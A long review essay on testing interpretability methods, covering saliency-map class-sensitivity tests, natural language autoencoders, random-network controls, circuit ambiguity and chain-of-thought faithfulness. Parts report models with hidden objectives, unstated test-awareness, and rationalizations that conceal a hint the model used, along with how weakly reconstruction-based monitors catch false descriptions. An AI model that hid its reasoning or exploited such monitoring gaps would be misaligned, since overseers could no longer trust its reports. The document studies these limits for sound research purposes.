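| ScoreCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

With the layers used in the main test, the existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases, and half of those passes came from DenseNet. All the methods passed again when the researchers retrained DenseNet with five random seeds on a smaller image collection, so the DenseNet passes were not due to chance in training. But when the researchers took the maps from the final normalization layer, four of the five existing methods failed, which would reduce the total to 6 of 20.

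Williamson and colleagues think the last convolution gives distinct maps because it is sparse and selective. They count fewer than 20 active channels per class there, against roughly 1,050 in the normalization layer. But the maps may be distinct because they leave out most of what the classifier reads. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolution has only 32 channels, so 20 active ones is not especially sparse. The network appends those 32 to the output of earlier layers, and the classifier reads all 1,920 channels. A map from the last convolution covers less than 2% of them, while one from the normalization layer covers them all. The normalization layer looks like the fairer choice, and with it DenseNet behaves like the other networks.

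### What the test can and can't establish

A method that fails this test may still be sensitive to class. Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt is compatible with a median overlap slightly below 50%. The p-values of 1.00 are more informative, because in a one-sided test they mean that the overlaps are clearly above 50%. But in a large sample, an overlap of 60% would produce such a value, even though 40% of the brightest pixels would differ. Showing insensitivity would take an equivalence test with a strict bound, perhaps an overlap of at least 90%. A method can also pass the test with an overlap of 45%, which is nine times what chance would give. The median overlap with a confidence interval would be more useful than any of these p-values.

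The Wilcoxon test also doesn't quite test the median unless the overlaps are spread symmetrically. If three photographs have overlaps of 10%, 55% and 60%, the median is 55%, but the rank of the one negative difference equals the sum of the ranks of the two positive ones. So a method whose maps usually match but occasionally differ completely could pass.

The maps are also coarse. ResNet-50's last grid is normally 7 by 7, so 5% of the picture is about two and a half cells, and the test mostly measures whether the brightest spot moves. Blank maps may be another problem. Williamson and colleagues note that ScoreCAM often produces identical or missing maps in their ResNet examples, although it passes the test on that network. A missing map has no meaningful brightest pixels, so a low overlap with one would not show that the map depends on the class.

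The most serious limitation is that a network's top two classes are often similar, like huskies and malamutes, so much of the same evidence supports both. A high overlap score can therefore mean either that the classes share evidence or that the method's map doesn't depend on the class.

One way around this is to use pictures in which the correct location depends on the class. In the grid pointing game, the tester joins photographs of different classes into one mosaic and checks whether the map for each class falls on its own photograph. *DAVE* (2026) uses this game to compare maps for vision transformers. The test is easy, so failing it is a serious flaw, but a method that passes may still be unable to distinguish similar classes, such as huskies and malamutes. Alternatively, the tester can alter the highlighted pixels and measure how the scores for both classes change, which also works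 on ordinary photographs.

### Earlier checks changed the model

The best-known tests of attribution maps keep the class fixed and change the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains another network on shuffled labels until it has memorized them (over 95% training accuracy), then compares its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. If the maps stay the same, they can't be showing what the network learned.

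Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both checks, and guided backpropagation failed. The results for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. When they ignored the sign of each pixel, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized several blocks of the network, but the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately if they kept the sign. They also showed that a plain edge detector, which uses no network, produces images that look much like some attribution maps.

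These checks overlap with the class test only in part. The class enters at the last layer, so a method whose maps don't change when that layer is random can hardly be sensitive to class. But passing the 2018 checks doesn't imply class sensitivity. Grad-CAM passed them, and it failed the top-two test on three of four networks. (The 2018 results for guided backpropagation were also somewhat exaggerated. Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the code that kept its maps identical even when the early layers were random. They still found no change when they randomized the last layer.)

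In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task confounds the 2018 comparison. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. The two networks' maps would then match even if the attribution method were perfect.

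They designed tasks on which the correct maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as those of an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from a particular group, here the espresso. The maps from guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Guided backpropagation passes by this standard, as do plain gradients.

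The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the top-two test, since most ImageNet photographs show one main object. But guided backpropagation is still a poor way to compare classes. Yona and Greenfeld showed, mostly with example pictures, that its maps depend on the network and the task, but they never switched the class within one trained network. When Sixt and colleagues did, the maps barely changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the sanity checks.

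### Subtracting what the classes share

If two maps look alike because the classes share evidence, an obvious repair is to remove the shared part. CASE does this to the gradient before making the map. It uses the network's record of errors to find the three classes most often confused with the target class and averages their gradients. It then subtracts whatever part of the target's gradient points in the same direction as that average:

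γ⊥ = γ − [⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / (‖γ̄‖² + ε)] γ̄

Here γ is the gradient for the target class, γ̄ is the average gradient for the confused classes, ⟨γ, γ̄⟩ is their dot product, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rest of the procedure resembles Grad-CAM, with γ⊥ in place of γ.

Suppose a network has two channels, one for fur and one for face markings, and the husky gradient is (3, 2) while the average gradient for similar breeds is (3, 1). The dot product is 11 and the squared length of the average is 10, so CASE subtracts 1.1 × (3, 1) and leaves (−0.3, 0.9). The markings remain, and the fur now counts slightly against "husky". This is a reasonable explanation of why the network predicted husky over similar breeds, but it would be misleading as an explanation of why it predicted husky at all, since fur contributed most to the husky score.

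CASE was the only method to pass the top-two test on every network, but its projection step makes the test easy to pass. If two classes are each other's only contrast class and their gradients have a cosine similarity of c, the projected gradients have a similarity of exactly −c, ignoring ε. For example, two nearly parallel gradients with a similarity of 0.9 become nearly opposite, with a similarity of −0.9. The main experiments used three contrast classes, which weakens the effect, but Williamson and colleagues found that using one, three, five or ten made little difference to the overlap. A good control would be running CASE on a network with random weights. If its maps differ between classes there too, the difference can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

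For this reason the check on faithfulness matters more. The researchers removed the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence in its answer fell. On VGG, CASE did significantly worse than LayerCAM and ScoreCAM. Confidence fell by 13.2 percentage points with CASE, 15.4 with LayerCAM and 14.7 with ScoreCAM. (According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but the paper's table shows a significantly smaller drop for Grad-CAM++, of 10.2 points.) On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than LayerCAM and AblationCAM. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference.

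A method that discards shared evidence can be expected to do worse on this measure, because shared evidence also supports the network's confidence. LayerCAM had the largest drop on VGG but failed the class test there. It may be the better choice for finding which pixels the answer depends on, but finding what separates two answers requires a contrast between them.

A fall in confidence in one class still doesn't show that the highlighted pixels favor that class over a rival. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, measured this more directly while reproducing a contrastive method by Wang and Wang. The method takes the map for one class and subtracts the maps for the other classes, each weighted by that class's probability. On bird photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 10%, ordinary Grad-CAM maps for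 the top two classes differed mostly in intensity, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. This result too is partly built into the method, because when only two classes have much probability, one map is roughly the other with its sign reversed.

They then blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as favoring the second class. Before the blurring, the second class had 28.8% of the probability shared by the top two classes. Keeping only the ordinary Grad-CAM regions raised its share to 46.1%, and keeping only the contrastive regions raised it to 75.9%. So the contrastive maps found pixels that favored one bird over the other, and did so much better than the ordinary maps. This kind of test is much stronger evidence than two maps that merely look different.

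### Transformers and language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and Williamson and colleagues limit their claims to them. A vision transformer instead divides a picture into patches and uses attention weights to combine information across them. Grad-CAM needs a grid whose cells correspond to places in the picture, and Eriksson and colleagues point out that a transformer is not guaranteed to provide one. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews adaptations of the method and finds that some researchers apply it to attention maps and others to patch activations. Two papers that both report "Grad-CAM" on a transformer may therefore have tested different methods, and the DenseNet reversal suggests that the choice could affect the results.

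In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) scored maps on how well they separate the top class from its closest rival in the same category. They blackened the pixels that a map marked as favoring one class over the other, in steps from 10% to 90% of the image, and averaged the resulting gap between the two classes' probabilities. On ImageNet with ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored 12.5, attention rollout 14.7 and the best method 20.1.

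Attention rollout beat Grad-CAM on Elisha and colleagues' measure of contrast, which is odd because standard rollout doesn't use the class at all. It multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, so it gives the same map for "husky" as for "flute". (Attention weights are never negative, so this is another long product of non-negative matrices.) Elisha and colleagues adapted some methods to contrastive questions, and rollout may have been one of them. Even an uninformative map would probably get a positive score on their measure, because by their definitions the top class is ahead before they blacken anything.

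*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer. Rollout's maps were consistently stable but poor at locating the object, and Grad-CAM-type methods were not very robust on transformers with global attention. Stability is usually desirable in an explanation, but a map can be stable partly because it doesn't depend on the class.

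For language models, the classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explained errors by attributing the difference between two logits, one for the wrong token the model produced and the other for a token that would have put it back on track. In one case, a user had forbidden commas and the model wrote one anyway. The researchers compared the comma with the word "and" to see which parts of the prompt had pushed the model toward each. A small model gave the word "commas" in the instruction too little weight, while a larger one counted it clearly against writing a comma.

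Tan and colleagues tried three other comparison tokens for each of 12 errors to see how much the choice mattered. On average, 7.5 of the 10 most important input tokens stayed the same. They take this as a sign that their conclusions are stable, but a 75% overlap would count as a failure in the CASE test.

The overlap alone doesn't establish either reading. Some overlap was inevitable because the wrong token was the same in every comparison, and its logit is one of the two terms in each difference. The overlap might also be correct, if the same words favored the comma over every alternative. A more informative experiment would remove those words and check whether the comma's logit fell relative to each alternative's. The researchers did part of this on 60 errors. In every case, masking top-ranked tokens (1.7 on average) stopped the wrong token from being the model's first choice. That is good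 evidence that the tokens mattered to the error, but it doesn't show that they mattered in the comparison with any particular alternative.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Tests like these are still needed for attribution methods that come with mathematical guarantees. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used methods, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a chosen baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

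Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these properties do not allow a user to infer how the model would respond to a change in the input. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and gives an applicant a 70% chance of approval at her present income and a 20% chance at the baseline income. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 50 points, the difference between the two, whatever the model does at other incomes. At her present income, her chance of approval could still be rising, or it could have peaked and begun to fall, so the attribution does not show whether earning more would help or hurt her.

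The theorem extends this to any number of features. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighborhood and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does. Then for any two behaviors near an input, such as rising and falling, there are two models that each show one of the behaviors but receive the same attribution. No rule applied to the attribution can have a worst-case hit rate above its worst-case false-alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 in the worst case.

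This result is about what the methods can guarantee, but Bilodeau and colleagues also offer some evidence on how often they fail in practice. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained networks on real data and tried to infer from attributions whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

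The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM or CASE, whose values don't have to add up to anything. It doesn't apply to plain gradients either, and the same paper proves that these do reveal whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. Nor does it condemn attributions for linear models, where most methods give the right answer. (A simple model is not always enough, though. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring features in groups avoids it.)

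The theorem also applies to maps that attribute the difference between two classes. The margin between "husky" and "flute" is itself an output of the network, so a complete and linear map of that margin has the same weakness if the possible margins are rich enough. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether the dog's head favors "husky" over "flute", a tester can cover the head in several ways, run the network each time and compare the two scores.

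## Testing descriptions of a model's internal activity

Readers can compare a heat map with the photograph it covers, but they have no similar way to check a description of a language model's internal activity. At each layer, and for each token of text, the model holds an activation, a list of several thousand numbers, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers represent. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives this as the reason for testing a written description of an activation indirectly, by having a second model try to rebuild the activation from the description.

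### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, the first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the internal code for a word would normally be. It then writes a description a few short paragraphs long. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study and estimates the original activation from the description.

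Training tries to minimize the squared distance between the two:

loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better estimates more probable.

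Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tuned both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty for drifting from this starting point helps keep the descriptions readable. Reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect guess. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the fine-tuning and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

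The loss uses one activation and one description. It never compares a true description with a false one, so it penalizes the verbalizer for a false claim only if the claim moves the guess away from h. Denamganaï measured how small this penalty can be in one released autoencoder, where the guess misses the activation by an angle of about 22 degrees, giving a loss of 0.146. Making a single claim false adds 0.06 degrees on average, which raises the loss by about half a percent. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

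Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. Similarly, a library's shelf mark can pick out a book even if someone has shelved it under the wrong subject.

### True accounts against near-copies

Denamganaï's October 2026 experiment, whose two main results appear earlier, tested identification and discrimination separately. It used 40 conversations between people and chatbots, and took one activation from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct near the end of each. The experiment treated the verbalizer's own description of the activation as the true account and compared it with up to eight other accounts of the same activation.

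In the identification test, the rivals were unedited descriptions of activations from other conversations. In the discrimination test, a language model that had not been trained with the autoencoder rewrote the true description, changing one claim but keeping the grammar, length and structure the same. One rival changed only the word "trademark", to "copyright". A rival counted as false if its new content did not occur in the conversation and a language model judged that the meaning had changed. Only 48% of the one-claim rivals were judged to have changed the meaning. Some of the others replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "benefits" with "advantages".

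The reconstructor turned each account into a vector and selected the account whose vector was closest to the real activation.

| Competing account | How often the true account won |
| --- | --- |
| Description of another conversation's activation | 320 of 320 |
| One claim changed, change of meaning confirmed | 60.2% (standard error 6.7 points, 35 conversations) |
| One word swapped mechanically, six methods | 48.0% to 50.9% |

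Rivals with two or four changed claims gave similar results, between 56% and 64% across all three groups. Fluent false rivals were slightly easier to reject than mechanical word swaps, which suggests a weak sensitivity to meaning. Denamganaï had predicted that they would be harder to reject.

A paraphrase control on 60 conversations makes it unlikely that the reconstructor treated the rival descriptions oddly because an outside model had written the changes. An outside model reworded each description without changing its claims, and the median rewording moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's account. Shuffling the original words moved it by 15.2%. However, 5% of the paraphrases moved it by over a quarter of that distance, for no reason that a reader could see in the text.

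Thirty-five conversations are too few to distinguish weak discrimination from none. But the result rules out strong discrimination, because even at 73%, the top of the 95% interval, a win for the true account would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7. The gap between 60% and 100% is far too large to be chance, so identification is much easier than discrimination, at least for this one autoencoder.

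The experiment tests whether the reconstruction score would have revealed the error if the verbalizer had written "copyright" instead of "trademark", not whether a person who had read the original description could spot the change. Denamganaï treats the result as an upper bound on what a human monitor could get from the description, since the reconstructor sees the real activation and trained alongside the verbalizer. That seems too strong, because the score may discard information. A small classifier reading the reconstructor's output separated original descriptions from altered ones 90.3% of the time, against 53.3% for the usual score. But those alterations were paraphrases, as true as the originals, so it is still unknown whether the discarded information is related to truth.

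All the rival descriptions were false because they claimed things that were not in the conversation. Anyone with the transcript could in principle have identified them without an interpretability tool, although Denamganaï has not yet run that control. Overseers want verbalizers for claims that no transcript can settle, such as what a model intends. The reconstructor might do better on those claims if intentions affect the activation more strongly than details of the conversation do, or it might do worse.

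### Confabulated detail

The experiment also assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, which is doubtful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the source text. For the released Qwen autoencoder, 92.6% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, and for three others the figure was 76% to 83%. In one case the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered three different names, all wrong. (Some unsupported claims are probably guesses about what comes next in the text, so these are not simply rates of falsehood.)

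If a claim was false before Denamganaï's rewriter changed it, the reconstructor had no true version to detect, and its score would move toward 50%. This possibility weakens the experiment, but it does not show that the verbalizer is accurate, because the original description would have been wrong.

The same descriptions are still informative. A language model that read only the description correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the source text, on matters such as topic and tense. Lek and colleagues also tried closely matched pairs, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After a few hundred training updates, the correct answer was typically 3 to 11 times as probable when the judge read the right description as when it read the other text's. This is a hard test of identification, and the result is more favorable than Denamganaï's. But the test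 compares descriptions of two different activations, not a true and a false description of the same activation.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control where a topic was known to be encoded, the test recovered it only 28% of the time. The reconstruction held up when the descriptions were paraphrased but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist. Specific facts were also much harder than the gist to read from the activation with a simple classifier. Many of the details may not be in the activation, in which case a verbalizer that writes them has to make them up.

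More training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlations with reconstruction were between 0.78 and 0.96, but two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

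A more telling experiment, in Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (2026), started one verbalizer from deliberately bad guesses, such as claiming that a baking recipe was about dogs. According to Denamganaï's account, it ended up explaining 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for the normal version, although a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible. For the normal version, 7.6% were judged plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Zhang and Turner avoid the word "true" because nobody knows what the activations encode. Still, the variance explained hardly differs between the two verbalizers, so it is very weak evidence for what either of them writes.

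Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens. In their checks, themes and recurring claims were more often true. They also found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. Their advice is useful for choosing what to investigate, but recurring claims are not independent evidence, because one verbalizer produces them all from overlapping activity.

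### Whose knowledge does the verbalizer report?

A verbalizer is a language model, so it can answer a question correctly without using the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a verbalizer without fine-tuning it, while LIT fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The questions came from standard benchmarks and asked for facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when given the original text and no activations, so these benchmarks cannot show that a verbalizer extracts any information beyond what is in the input text.

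The researchers then invented people with made-up attributes and trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on this information. If a verbalizer reports what the target has learned, it should name these attributes. When the attributes fitted the person's apparent background, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and attributes were pure fantasy, both methods scored zero on every question.

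A score of zero is not conclusive, since the facts might have been hard to find in those particular activations. The reverse experiment is more worrying. Li and colleagues taught the verbalizer about the fantasy people and used a target model that had not been taught about them. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, but LIT averaged 27% over six attributes and Patchscopes averaged 37%. When both models had been taught about the people, the averages were 24% and 35%. The set-ups differ somewhat and some correct answers are lucky guesses, but the results show no sign that the target's knowledge mattered.

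Neither method is a natural language autoencoder, and the models were small. The same problem could still affect one of the most striking results for autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a model that had learned a hidden objective from training documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the study, although the autoencoder's own training data did not mention it. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so, as the researchers acknowledge, its weights already contained knowledge of the study. Running the verbalizer on activations from an ordinary model would help to show where the references came from. If its descriptions still named the study, those references would not be evidence about the audited model.

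### Claims that no transcript can settle

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose using the descriptions mainly to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any of them indicated an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the share of responses counted as aware, or left it unchanged, in all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

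So the measure responds to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief. An internal state that encoded benchmark formatting, or the artificiality of a prompt, would respond to the same changes in the same way. The experiments do not distinguish between the explanations "the model believes that this is a test" and "the prompt is formatted like a test". Applying the measure to real users' requests written in benchmark format might distinguish them.

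Interventions are a stronger check because they test a description against the model's behavior instead of relying on the reconstruction score. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes one couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activity. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

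This shows that the difference vector affects the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was right. Šekrst and Geld point out that in a similar experiment on rewards, the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt containing the same words. A useful control would add the same vector at a token whose description does not mention a rhyme. If the model still wrote "mouse", the success of the intervention would be little evidence that the verbalizer had found a plan.

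### Three proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor must make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and a description correctly narrows this to "left or right". The average of left and right is zero, so the description does not improve the guess. Guessing "right" gives a loss of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2, which is also the best possible average without the description. Training therefore does not reward ruling out up and down.

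The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, a description that rules out "up" now helps. The verbalizer's reward adds up this benefit over many noise levels. The table compares ordinary training with Flow-NLA.

| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Classification questions answered correctly |
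| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% |

Writing defects also fell by a third to a half. On another task, predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, scores fell by 2 and 4 points on two models and rose by 2 on the third. The descriptions did improve, but most of their claims are still unsupported. The new reward also favors descriptions that rule out other activations, which is different from ruling out false accounts of the same activation. Lek and colleagues did not test the reward against rival descriptions that differ in one claim.

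Dingeto changes the model under study instead of the autoencoder. During training, extra linear classifiers use one of the model's layers to predict chosen facts about the text, such as whether a particular word occurred. Their errors are added to the model's loss, which trains the model to keep those facts easy to read. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, a newly trained verbalizer then named words truthfully 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the extra training. An independent classifier ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with probability 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary model. When an adversary edited descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the classifier still scored 0.952, while its counterpart on the ordinary model fell to 0.508, about the level of guessing. With 64 chosen words, any loss in the model's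 language ability was too small to distinguish from zero.

This method relies mostly on the independent classifier, so it mainly detects the verbalizer's errors rather than correcting them. It covers only content that someone chose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the trained model had no advantage (0.66 against 0.70). The method also makes content readable without showing that the model uses it, and altering the layer in question hardly changed the model's behavior.

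The most direct repair would be to add a discriminative training term that compares true accounts with rivals, as Denamganaï proposes. A standard form is the hinge loss, max(0, γ − s(true) + s(rival)), where s is the score of an account and γ is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the true account scores at least γ higher than its best rival. Nobody has reported a measured effect for this proposal. It also needs accounts that are known to be true, which are missing for a model's plans or beliefs. In a related attempt with discouraging results, Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but a separate audit found no improvement.

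### Random networks as a control

Researchers also explain internal activity without writing descriptions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a review is positive, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and people then try to label those directions. In circuit analysis, researchers look for a small part of the network that carries out a behavior. All three methods can produce convincing results for a network that has learned nothing.

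*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study of 2009 in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because nobody had corrected for the number of regions tested. The equivalent for AI is to run the whole analysis on a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism in question. The simplest null model has the same architecture with random weights:

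1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the score.
2. Replace the weights with random values and run exactly the same analysis. Repeat this B times.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. This is the p-value.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The size of the difference matters too. If a probe for sentiment is right 85% of the time on the trained network and 78% on random ones, it beats guessing by 35 points, but only 7 of those points can be due to what the network learned.

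The paper demonstrates the problem on a randomly initialized BERT language model, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, several components of the model's activity correlated significantly with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. A random network still turns "terrible" and "wonderful" into different vectors, and a probe can learn from its labels which vectors go with which sentiment. A probe can therefore read sentiment from a network's activations even if the network doesn't compute sentiment.

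Like the randomization checks on attribution maps, this is a low bar, as the paper notes. Beating a random network shows that training made a difference, but not that the proposed explanation of the difference is correct. Other null models can narrow down the possible explanations. A tester can randomize a single block of layers to see whether that block matters, or shuffle the labels to see how much the probe could have learned by itself.

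### Many circuits for one network

Even a real effect can have several explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They counted a circuit as perfect if it gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed.

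They found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true. To test whether a network follows a given algorithm, researchers replace an intermediate value with the one it would have had for a different input, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both passed this test perfectly. Together, the two algorithms fitted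 the network in 159 different ways.

The researchers count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, so some of the explanations in the total matter less than others. A disagreement about location is serious for someone who wants to know which neurons to edit, but not for someone who only wants to know how the network computes XOR. Both have a problem when two different algorithms fit the network perfectly.

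Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Counting every circuit in a large language model is impossible, so it is not known how far these results apply to such models.

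*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why a behavior can have several explanations. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between them. For example, many probes can fit the same few hundred examples but disagree about new ones. Researchers can address this by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, such as by limiting how complicated a probe can be. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behavior. Removing one may then change nothing because another takes over, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. This calls for more varied interventions, such as disabling mechanisms in combination. If several explanations still fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of whichever one the method happened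 to find.

### Better methods and practical usefulness

Many of the fixes for these problems so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical controls that researchers added one method at a time. The paper makes this point in response to the objection that the problems are early ones that better methods will fix. It argues that expecting such controls from every method would be more efficient. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either, because many incompatible circuits can be equally small and equally accurate.

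Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, or even true, if it helps people predict or control a model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and it is right for many purposes. An engineer who can reliably stop a fault by editing one circuit may not care that editing another would have worked too. But according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a benchmark of usefulness can mislead just as easily if it lacks a null model or an estimate of uncertainty.

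The audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. Agents with an autoencoder found the cause of the model's misbehavior more often than agents without one, and that practical result stands regardless of any argument about reconstruction. A stricter comparison would add the control with borrowed explanations by giving some agents descriptions from a different conversation. Usefulness in one audit also does not guarantee usefulness in the next, because two explanations that predict a model's known behavior equally well can imply different behavior in a situation nobody has tried.

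## Testing reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought could be part of the computation that produces the answer, whereas a description of internal activity reports on a computation that has already taken place. A language model writes one token at a time and reads back everything it has written, so a model that has worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2% can use that result when it picks an option. It could also settle on the option while reading the question and then write a rationalization, which is reasoning composed to fit an answer already chosen.

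The text alone may not show which of these happened. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. On an algebra problem, the model reasoned its way to the wrong option, E. When given a hint that the answer was B, which was correct, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. Even a reader who checked the answer would have had no reason to suspect that the model had been given a hint.

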